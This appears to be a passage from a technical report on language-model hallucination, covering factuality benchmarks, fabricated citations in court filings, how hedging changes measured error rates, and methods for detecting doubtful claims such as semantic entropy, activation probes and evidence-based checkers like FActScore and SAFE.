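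The wording of the prompt can have a larger effect than any of this. Google made SimpleQA Verified from OpenAI's SimpleQA by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting the answer key, which left 1,000 short questions. A grader model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Google then calculates an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The two sets of results in the table would score 59 and 63. When Google introduced the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 55.6.

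The research group Epoch AI runs the same questions but reports plain accuracy. According to Epoch's *SimpleQA Verified*, without further instructions Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Accuracy therefore depended heavily on how readily each model guessed. On 27 August 2026, Epoch began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for errors and asking for their single best guess. The average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%.

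Epoch's newer scores are a better measure of what a model can recall, but subtracting them from 100% does not give a hallucination rate. The models were asked to guess, so a wrong answer is not a guess presented as fact.

Both benchmarks ask separate factual questions. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) tests conversations instead, because early errors can lead to later ones. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and requires the model to cite sources inline for its factual claims. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. An automated judge then searches the web for evidence and reads the documents it finds.

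The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported the first results. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, the lowest rate of any configuration tested. GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search hallucinated in 38.2%. These models are about a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models people use now. The effect of search is more likely to hold for newer models. Search cut Claude's rate by about half on the same questions, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states whether the model could look things up.

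### Fewer invented references, more court cases

Invented references are among the easiest hallucinations to count, since a cited work either exists or doesn't. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake.

Queen and Zou (2026) gave the same prompts to newer models for *The shelf life of LLM findings*. The paper rechecks 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Recent ones such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, although some models still did. Turner (2026), in a blog post about the paper, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the best models' rate of invented citations as at or approaching zero.

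Queen and Zou classify the 2023 finding as "expired", which means that the trend across models has fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the finding could count as expired while one reference in nine was still fake. The leading models' individual results are stronger evidence than this label. The test also measures only whether a cited work exists, and a real paper may not support the sentence that cites it. Two related problems, hallucinations in niche subjects and invented names of software packages, had weakened but not expired.

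Courts are reporting more and more fabricated citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, typically fake citations. It held 149 cases on 9 June 2025 and 690 on 16 December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). The database grew by about three cases a day in the first period and five a day in the second.

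These two trends are compatible. The database can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI. If that number grows faster than the error rate falls, the number of bad filings still rises. A ruling in October may also concern a brief written months earlier with an older model. And the people who file these documents may not be using the best models.

Better detection might explain part of the growth, but eDiscovery Today is sceptical because it would expect better detection to have also turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. The database misses every fake citation that no court noticed, so its count is a minimum. The count also can't be used to estimate how likely a lawyer's next reference is to be invented.

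### What a hedge does to the count

So far, this report has classified each claim as right, wrong or absent. Demotion adds a fourth category, claims that are present but hedged, and the error rate then depends on how the grader scores them.

Suppose a text contains 100 claims, of which 25 are false. A detector flags 20 of the false claims and 15 of the true ones as doubtful. The writer can leave the text alone, hedge the flagged claims or delete them.

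| | Leave | Hedge | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| False claims in the text | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| True claims stated plainly | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| True claims weakened by a hedge | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| True claims lost | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Hedging cuts the number of confident errors from 25 to 5, as deletion does. It also keeps the 15 true claims that deletion would remove, though in a weaker form. But a reader who overlooks the hedges still reads all 25 false claims as confident.

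A reader who notices the hedges can tell a fairly safe group of claims from a very unsafe one. Of the 65 claims without a hedge, 5 (about 8%) are false, compared with 20 of the 35 hedged claims (57%). The detector doesn't have to be unusually good to achieve this. If we treat "flagged" and "not flagged" as its only two scores, its AUROC is 0.80, within the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found to be typical.

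The text contains the same false claims before and after hedging. A grader who excuses hedged errors will nevertheless report that the error rate fell from 25% to 5%, while one who ignores hedges will report 25% both times. The AA-Omniscience formula would show a larger drop if the grader treated every hedged claim as an abstention. Before hedging, all 25 claims that were not right were wrong, so the rate was 100%. Afterwards there are 60 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 35 abstentions, so the rate is 5/40, or 12.5%.

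Excusing hedged errors also makes the score easy to game. A writer who put "possibly" in front of all 100 claims would have no confident errors, but would also weaken 75 true claims. The number of confident errors is therefore informative only together with the number of true claims weakened. Ignoring hedges has the opposite fault, because marking uncertain claims as uncertain then does nothing to improve a model's score.

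Graders of short answers have to make the same choice. Epoch's grader checks whether a response contains the correct piece of information, and uses "not attempted" only for responses stating that the model can't come up with the answer. "Probably 1974" is an attempt, so the grader would presumably mark it wrong for the museum that opened in 1988, just as it would mark "1974" wrong.

### A test in which a hedge does not cancel a claim

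*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small pilot study published in November, took the strict approach. It concerns assistants that answer from supplied reference material that covers only part of a question. For example, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough. If the material covers only the first two, a good answer uses it for those and leaves the third open.

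Mohammadi wrote five such three-part questions about UK immigration, international education and software tools. Each came with six versions of the reference material. Three covered one part each, two covered two parts, and one covered all three. This produced 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones.

The incomplete versions were meant to invite a conclusion that the material doesn't support. One said that visa applicants pay a health surcharge and that their dependants have the same entitlement to health care as they do, but it didn't say what the surcharge covers. A model could easily conclude that paying it makes health care free for the whole family.

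A judge model gave each part of each answer a separate verdict. For an uncovered part, the assistant could say that it didn't know, refer the user elsewhere or leave the part out. A hedged guess, such as "I don't know, but it usually depends on X", counted as an unsupported claim even if it was true. For a covered part, the judge checked whether the assistant had added anything unsupported. Turning "may" into "will" or "most" into "all" counted as an addition.

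Under these rules, marking an ungrounded claim as uncertain earns no credit. The sentence "Since admission is free and volunteers staff the desk, it probably lives on donations" would fail because the museum's leaflet doesn't mention donations. That seems right for an immigration adviser whose employer wants answers only from the official guidance, but too strict for a reader who wants to know what the leaflet suggests. Mohammadi measures whether an answer stays within its material, not whether it misleads anyone.

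The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. Each answered every case five times, first with the reference material alone and then with an added instruction to answer only from the material and point out any gaps in it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 then judged the same answers. Each cell in the table gives the percentage from Haiku's judgments first and Sonnet's second.

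| Model and prompt | Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | Covered parts with an unsupported addition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, material only | 71% / 85% | 25% / 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, material only | 90% / 93% | 26% / 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with instruction | 0% / 2% | 2% / 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction | 6% / 9% | 8% / 19% |

Both models filled most of the gaps from their own knowledge without the instruction, but almost stopped when given it. The high rates in the first two rows therefore reflect the models' default behavior rather than an inability to leave gaps unfilled. The instruction also led Llama to leave 7% of the covered parts unanswered, up from 1%, while Claude showed no such increase.

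In most of the remaining failures, the model overstated the source by dropping a qualification. Where the source said that many job sites prohibit bots, a model answered the user's question with a flat "No". Where the source said "Most programmes require 6.5", a model gave 6.5 as the required score.

These cases were also hard to judge. Mohammadi labelled samples of 30 parts by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. Under an early version of the rules, which had no category for additions, Mohammadi and the judge agreed on 28 parts. In the last round, under the final rules, Mohammadi agreed with the Haiku judge on 20 of 30 parts and with the Sonnet judge on 22. Mohammadi reread the disagreements and found that the judge had missed some strengthened answers, but also that some harmless paraphrases had been labelled by hand as errors.

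Whether one model looked better than the other also depended on the judge. Without the instruction, the Haiku judge rated 54% of the parts as properly handled for Claude and 44% for Llama. The Sonnet judge's figures were 30% and 32%, too close to tell the models apart. The Haiku judge might favour answers from its own model, or it might be more lenient in general, since it also rated Llama higher than the Sonnet judge did. These data don't show which explanation is right.

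The pilot is too small to rank models. One person wrote the cases, the rules and the hand labels, and both judges come from the same company. Its results could also change from day to day. In earlier runs, Mohammadi had reduced the randomness in the models' word choice as far as the settings allowed, but one case still gave the same verdict in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite verdict in all three runs six days later. The final study therefore sampled each answer five times.

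Mohammadi also tried an existing automatic measure, RAGAS faithfulness, which calculates the share of statements in an answer that the supplied material supports. All 20 hand-labelled answers scored below full marks, including the five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims, partly because the measure counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement.

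## Detecting doubtful claims from the model alone

A developer has to find the doubtful claims before hedging them. One way is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. A developer with access to the model's internal activity can also train a small classifier on it, and anyone can ask the model how confident it is. These methods need no search engine or reference document, so they also work on questions that no available source covers.

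### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

A model that has learned a fact usually gives the same answer on every run, while a model that is guessing often gives different ones. Semantic entropy turns this difference into a score. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the 2024 *Nature* article, Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. Ask the model the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
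2. Group the answers by meaning. Another language model judges whether one answer entails another, which means that if the first is true, the second must be true as well. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how spread out the answers are:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is a group's share of the answers, and the sum runs over all groups. The full method weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. A simpler version counts the answers, so it works without access to the probabilities. It performed about as well.

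Suppose a model gives the opening year of a museum as 1974 in six of ten answers, 1981 in three and 1969 in one. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, there is one group with p = 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30.

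Without the grouping, "In 1974" and "The museum opened in 1974" would count as different answers, and the model would look uncertain even though it gave the same year each time. But grouping can also separate answers that agree. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The year doesn't entail the exact date, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

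Farquhar and colleagues tested six models, now several generations old, with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. The average AUROC over the 30 pairs of model and question set was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) later reported 0.91 on trivia questions with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.81 with Llama-3.3-70B. On long answers, an adapted version of semantic entropy reached only 0.60 to 0.72.

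The method needs no labelled examples, but the developer has to generate ten extra answers and compare each new one, in both directions, with one member of every existing group. This takes 9 comparisons if all ten answers agree and 45 if they all differ.

Semantic entropy also scores the question rather than a particular answer. In the museum example, it is 0.90 whether the user sees 1974 or 1969, although the model answered 1974 six times as often. The intrinsic confidence that Yona and colleagues calculate from contradictions would be 0.6 for 1974 and 0.1 for 1969, which is more useful for deciding how strongly to hedge the answer the user sees.

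### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A long answer contains many claims, and two versions of it may agree on some and differ on others. They may also mention different facts without contradicting each other. If a program regenerated one sentence of a biography several times, one version might describe the person's family and another the person's profession. The entropy would be high even if the model could reliably state both facts.

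Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by splitting the biography into claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim could answer. The original model answers each question three times, and the researchers compute the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. The claim's score is the average entropy across its questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this score separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

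The amount of computation rises quickly. If a text has 20 claims, the program writes two questions for each, and the model answers each question three times, the model has to produce 120 more short answers.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) omits the questions and instead generates several complete new answers to the original prompt, then compares each sentence of the first answer with them. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) uses the version that performed best, in which a classifier estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the sentence. The sentence's score is the average of these probabilities. If the ten answers about the museum were the new answers, "It opened in 1974" would score about 0.4, because four of them contradict it, and "It opened in 1969" would score about 0.9.

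SelfCheckGPT therefore scores the claim itself and, like the simpler version of semantic entropy, needs only the model's text. Its weakness is that a new biography may not mention the opening year, and then it can't contradict the claim.

It performed only slightly better than chance in a recent comparison. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran it with ten samples on twelve open models. Its average AUROC, where chance is 0.5, was 0.56 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, and 0.54 on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA is especially hard for any method based on consistency, because a model that has learned a misconception tends to repeat it.

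### Falsehoods that a model repeats every time

If all ten answers sampled from a model give 1974 as the year the museum opened, the semantic entropy is 0 and no sample contradicts the claim, even if the museum opened in 1988. A false answer given with high intrinsic confidence is a confident hallucination. Consistency checks cannot detect it because they measure only whether the model's answers agree with each other.

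How often a model repeats the same wrong answer depends on which errors one counts. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave identical outputs in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of general-knowledge questions. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues looked only at wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95, and 68% of these came back when they sampled again. Among all answers at or above that probability, agreement between samples barely distinguished right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54 in the two models tested (0.5 is chance).

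Making the sampling more random doesn't solve the problem. In Mistral-7B, it reduced the share of confident errors that persisted from 68% to 44%, but the correct answer appeared in only 12% of cases and the AUROC was still only 0.55.

Those models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, but much larger ones also repeat their errors. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, many wrong answers from frontier models passed the consistency check because the model judged its two answers consistent. More samples would probably have caught some of these errors, but not the ones that a model repeats every time.

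Post-training seems to make confident hallucinations more common. Huang and colleagues tested five models before and after post-training, on about 22,000 questions each. Each model gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers to which it assigned a probability of at least 0.95 before post-training, and between 560 and 2,061 afterwards.

Part of the explanation may lie in direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. It minimises

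−ln σ(βΔ)

where Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the other, β is a positive constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The slope of this loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which is never zero. Widening the gap therefore always lowers the loss, even when the model knows nothing that favours either answer.

Huang and colleagues capped the gap, with a lower cap where the model had been uncertain before training. After one pass through the data, Mistral-7B made 1,591 confident errors with the cap and 1,630 without it. After eight passes, it made 1,559 with the cap and 2,409 without it, so the cap mostly prevented an increase in errors.

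Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) showed in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can hallucinate with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports how often newer models make errors despite having the knowledge, but doesn't limit the count to confident errors. The models chose between two candidates and separately answered questions about the two facts they needed for the choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both facts right in 66 of its 182 wrong choices, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 74 of its 92.

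Rewording the question can expose some of these errors, which Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions, even when repeating it does not. If the model gives the same wrong answer to every version, comparing its answers may not reveal the error. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that false answers given with unusually high confidence can persist even when the model is shown evidence against them.

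### Training a probe on the model's activity

While a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. To train one, a developer collects answers from the model, labels them as right or wrong, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, then learns one weight for each number:

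probability of hallucination = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The model computes h anyway, so running the probe adds very little work. The expensive part is the labelling. The developer also needs access to the activations, which companies that sell closed models generally do not provide.

Obeso and colleagues built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They chose these items, which they call entities, because an entity has a clear beginning and end, while a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

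Five open models wrote long, detailed answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in them and labeled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The last two labels counted as hallucinated, so the probes learned to flag some claims that may be true but that Claude could not confirm by searching. The full training set held about 25,000 answers, including some short ones to trivia questions.

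The labels contained errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a separate test with planted mistakes, the labelling system found 81% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

An entity usually has several tokens, and often only one of them is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be in the final "02". Training therefore gradually shifts from using every token to using the highest-scoring token in each entity, and that token's score becomes the entity's score.

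Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version, which adds small sets of adjustable weights, called adapters, to the model. The adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes, so the training has to penalise departures from the original model. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
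| Long medical answers (not in training) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems (not in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

These results are among the best for any method that uses only the model, but the probes still make many errors. On long answers, the best probes caught about 70% of the invented entities at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the real ones. In a text with 100 names and dates, 20 of them invented, such a probe would flag 14 invented and 8 real ones, and miss the other 6 invented ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use.

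The probes can also miss false claims about how real things are related. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" is false, but both the person and the city exist, so there is no invented entity to flag.

A probe can also check text written by another model. When Obeso and colleagues ran one model's probe on another model's answers, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the probe's own model. A developer could therefore check a closed model's answers by running them through an open model with a probe, though this takes extra computation. Every probe did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the probe's model hadn't learned some facts that the larger one had.

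Some internal signals can be used without labels. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) presents HIDE, a method that measures the statistical dependence between a model's activations for the prompt and those for its answer. Weak dependence suggests a hallucination. HIDE needs only one answer and no training. On six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, its AUROC averaged about 3% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best multi-sample method tested, and it took about half the computing time.

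### Whether probes work on new subjects

A probe can score well by learning quirks of the data set it was trained on. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of six popular test sets make this easy, because the model reads a supplied answer instead of writing its own. In HaluEval, one of the four, the false answers are worded so differently from the correct ones that a program had an AUROC of 0.98 just by comparing texts. The researchers' own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on the supplied answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

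On HaluBench, where the answers are treated as the model's own, DRIFT and an older probe called SAPLMA both averaged 0.88 over the twelve models. The highest score was 0.94, for SAPLMA on Gemma-3-12b. SAPLMA reads a single layer at the last token and takes about a tenth of a second per answer, while SelfCheckGPT needs ten more runs of the model. But the text comparison alone reached 0.77 on HaluBench, so wording may explain part of the probes' success there too.

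Both probes failed on RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stay faithful to supplied documents. DRIFT scored 0.47 and SAPLMA 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results table lists 0.78 for a method that measures how much the model's activations vary between ten samples. That method scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA because the activations varied less for popular myths than for true answers.

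Probes usually performed much worse when moved from one test set to another. In a separate transfer experiment, a DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 there, but 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. Another, trained on legal questions, scored 0.35 on HaluBench, so it ranked a right answer as more suspicious than a wrong one more often than not.

The variety of the training data may explain why Obeso and colleagues got better results in medicine and mathematics. Their probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. On short answers, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones. Short questions take much less work to label, but a developer who wants to check long answers should label long ones.

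Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to make probes transfer more easily by changing the labels. Ordinary probes can learn, for instance, that short answers are more often right. Bhandari and colleagues added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to recognise whether that word was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so answer length alone no longer predicted the label.

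The probes were trained on TriviaQA alone, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. On questions from HaluEval, which the models answered in their own words, the AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74. On PopQA, whose questions are about obscure subjects, it was 0.57 to 0.68. The new probes beat conventional ones in five of the six comparisons.

It is less clear that the labels caused the improvement. The probes that transferred best were non-linear, and a non-linear probe could still use answer length by combining it with another clue, such as whether the answer is followed by "True". The two kinds of probe also read the activations at different tokens, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge.

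### Asking the model how confident it is

The easiest check is to ask the model how confident it is. This takes one short extra response, needs no training data and works in any chat window. A developer who can see token probabilities can use a finer measure called P(True), which is the probability that the model replies "True" when shown its answer and asked whether it is true.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of P(True) that also showed the model its other sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples from the same set of questions. Even with this help, its average AUROC was 0.70, against 0.79 for semantic entropy. Its scores rose with model size, so the researchers suggested that it might become more competitive. On GPT-4's biographies, it did slightly better than semantic entropy, excluding the 20% of claims that each method scored as most doubtful.

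Later results don't show a clear improvement. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured 0.68 on TruthfulQA, 0.60 on HaluBench and 0.55 on RAGTruth with Llama-3.3-70B. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models usually reported lower confidence in hallucinated answers than in correct ones, but the difference did not reliably separate the two across model families.

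A model's stated confidence comes from the same system that produced the answer, so it will often be high for a confident hallucination. It may also be high for errors that sampling would catch. The model in the museum example could well give 95% as its confidence in 1974 and then give another year in four of ten answers.

### Do models represent truth?

A probe can work only if the model's activity differs between true and false claims. Researchers disagree about whether such a difference amounts to a representation of truth that a developer could rely on.

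Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may lack the information to separate all their errors from their correct answers. As evidence, they note that probes transfer poorly and that models produce confident hallucinations. They also cite an attempt to train models to confess, in which the models learned to admit intentional safety violations but not hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model cannot learn to report an error that it doesn't represent internally.

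That conclusion doesn't follow from the confession experiment alone, because a model may contain information that it doesn't use in its answers, as Nguyen and colleagues found in their study of abstention.

Probes may also transfer poorly because they learned the wrong thing from narrow data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Each scored above 0.95 on the type of statement it was trained on, but some failed on other types, including one trained on a particular kind of lie, which scored about 0.28. A single probe trained on all the types did well on all of them, so the narrow probes had missed a general signal. A sceptic can reply that this probe was trained on examples of every type, while a developer needs one that works on types it wasn't trained on.

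A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on early-layer activations for simple factual statements got almost every negated statement backwards, with an AUROC close to 0. Perhaps they had learned to detect whether the words in a sentence belong together, which is a poor guide to truth when the sentence contains "not". Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled negation well.

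Bhandari and colleagues regard their transfer results as evidence that models carry a general signal of correctness. *HACK* (2025) supports a narrower version of this view. Its probes targeted hallucinations that models produce despite having the relevant knowledge, and they lost less than 5% when moved between different ways of prompting these errors.

Even a probe that transfers well may be detecting something other than truth. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that used a model's activations on the question alone to predict whether it would answer correctly. The model had not yet answered, so the signal must concern the question, such as how familiar the subject is. A familiarity signal is useful for deciding where to hedge, but it would miss an error about a famous person and cast doubt on a correct statement about an obscure one.

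Confident hallucinations are the hardest test for detection methods, and the results of Huang and colleagues don't clearly support either side. They trained linear probes on 2,000 correct answers and 2,000 errors, all of which the model had given a probability of at least 0.95. In the middle and late layers of a Mistral-7B model after preference training, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80, far higher than agreement between samples did. However, the right and wrong answers came from different questions, so the probes may again have been detecting how obscure the subject was.

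The correct answer was often hard to find in the model. When Mistral-7B made a confident error about an obscure subject, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked 42nd among the model's candidates for the next token, compared with sixth for trivia questions. A model's activity can therefore contain a sign that a claim is doubtful without containing the correct answer. That sign is enough for a developer who only wants to hedge the claim.

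## Checking claims against evidence

Outside evidence can expose even an error that a model repeats every time, such as a wrong opening year for the museum. A check against evidence has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Look for evidence on each claim, in documents the user supplied, in an encyclopedia or on the web.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it.
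4. Combine the verdicts, for instance into the share of claims that the evidence supports.

The third step is an entailment check. In *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2023) ask whether an ordinary reader would agree that the claim is true according to the source. A model sorts each sentence into entailment, contradiction or neutral, and they count both contradiction and neutral as hallucination. This suits their purpose of rewriting an answer until it fits its source, but it discards the difference between a claim the source refutes and one it doesn't mention.

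### FActScore and SAFE

The design goes back largely to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who checked biographies written by three AI systems against Wikipedia. They split the text more finely than into sentences, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score of one answer is

FActScore = facts that Wikipedia supports ÷ all facts in the answer

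and a model's score is the average over the answers it gives, leaving out refusals. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether Wikipedia supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that Wikipedia doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions.

Human checkers gave ChatGPT a score of 58%, but their work cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it. One model lists the facts, a program retrieves Wikipedia passages, and another model judges each fact true or false. When ChatGPT judged the facts in its own biographies, the score was 90% without the passages and 65% with them.

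A smaller model combined with a second statistical check gave a score of 59%, the closest to the human score. ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported ones, while the smaller system's mistakes cancelled out in the overall score. A developer who wants to hedge particular claims therefore can't assume that a system with an accurate overall score will judge each claim correctly.

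SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, searches Google instead of Wikipedia, so it can check text on many more subjects. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), SAFE also adds a step that rewrites vague references, so that "It relies on donations" would become "The Skerry Lamp Museum relies on donations", and another that filters out claims irrelevant to the question.

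Newer systems keep this outline but change the steps. *ElementCheck* (2026) summarises several of these systems. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. VeriFastScore trains a small model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact reads longer stretches of documents instead of search snippets, and it avoids some searches by first checking how confident a model is about a claim. It could therefore miss a hallucination that the model is confident about.

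The way a system combines its verdicts has changed too. A plain share of supported claims rewards answers that contain very little. In the tests by Amatya and colleagues, a model trained with a method called FAITH had the highest share of any model on biographies, with an average of 0.6 claims per answer. VeriScore therefore also measures recall:

recall = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

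where K is the number of claims a typical answer contains. The final score is the harmonic mean of recall and the share supported. This creates an opening for padding, because a true but irrelevant claim raises the score. Amatya and colleagues found such filler in about two fifths of the long answers.

### How finely to split

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues for splitting text before checking it, because correct text can hide an isolated error. A checker that reads a whole paragraph may approve it because nearly all of it is right.

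Models usually split text into claims without changing its meaning. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found that one misstated the original and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. But when Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, the two lists of claims were identical in fewer than half of the cases.

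If a checker accepts a claim only when every piece of it passes, a single bad split can make it reject a true claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) and *CLATTER* (2025) both use this rule. One example prompt in *CLATTER* splits "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into five pieces, including "the doors are paint". A checker that correctly rejected that piece would have to reject the whole claim.

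Ordinary checking errors also add up. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported pieces, independently of each other, a true claim with four pieces fails 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of the time.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomCite*, measured the effect of splitting claims in a system that checks answers about scanned documents. Each claim in these answers cites a page, and AtomCite compares the whole claim with that page's text and image. The researchers tested it on 928 citations, about two thirds of which had planted errors. It judged about 93% of the citations correctly, whether it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

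Qian and colleagues then added a step that split each claim into finer facts and required every fact to pass. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, though the smallest drop, with GPT-5.6 Sol, could be due to chance. They attribute the drop to errors on single facts, which compound when a claim contains several. AtomCite divides the answer into claims before this step, so the result is evidence only against splitting those claims further.

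Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, found a larger drop. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare claims from a research assistant with scientific abstracts. When they told it to split the claims before comparing them, its F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.49 to 0.44. The model would reject a claim over one unsupported detail when the human annotators had accepted it for its overall meaning. The test was unusually hard because it contained only cases on which an expert and a model had at first disagreed.

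Earlier studies also disagree about whether splitting claims into smaller pieces helps with checking them. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) hypothesizes that splitting helps only if the checker has evidence matching each piece and judges the pieces reliably, which could explain the disagreement.

Other methods check details without judging fragments in isolation. To find evidence, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) breaks a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how. It then scores that evidence against the full claim. Lei and colleagues first check the whole sentence. If it passes, they check it again for each name, date or similar detail, marking that detail within the full sentence.

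### When the parts pass and the whole is false

Suppose the model had written that the museum displays 212 lamps with Fresnel lenses. A program might split this into "The museum displays 212 lamps" and "The museum displays lamps with Fresnel lenses". The leaflet supports both, but only some of the lamps have Fresnel lenses, so the original sentence is false.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees splitting a claim will preserve its truth.

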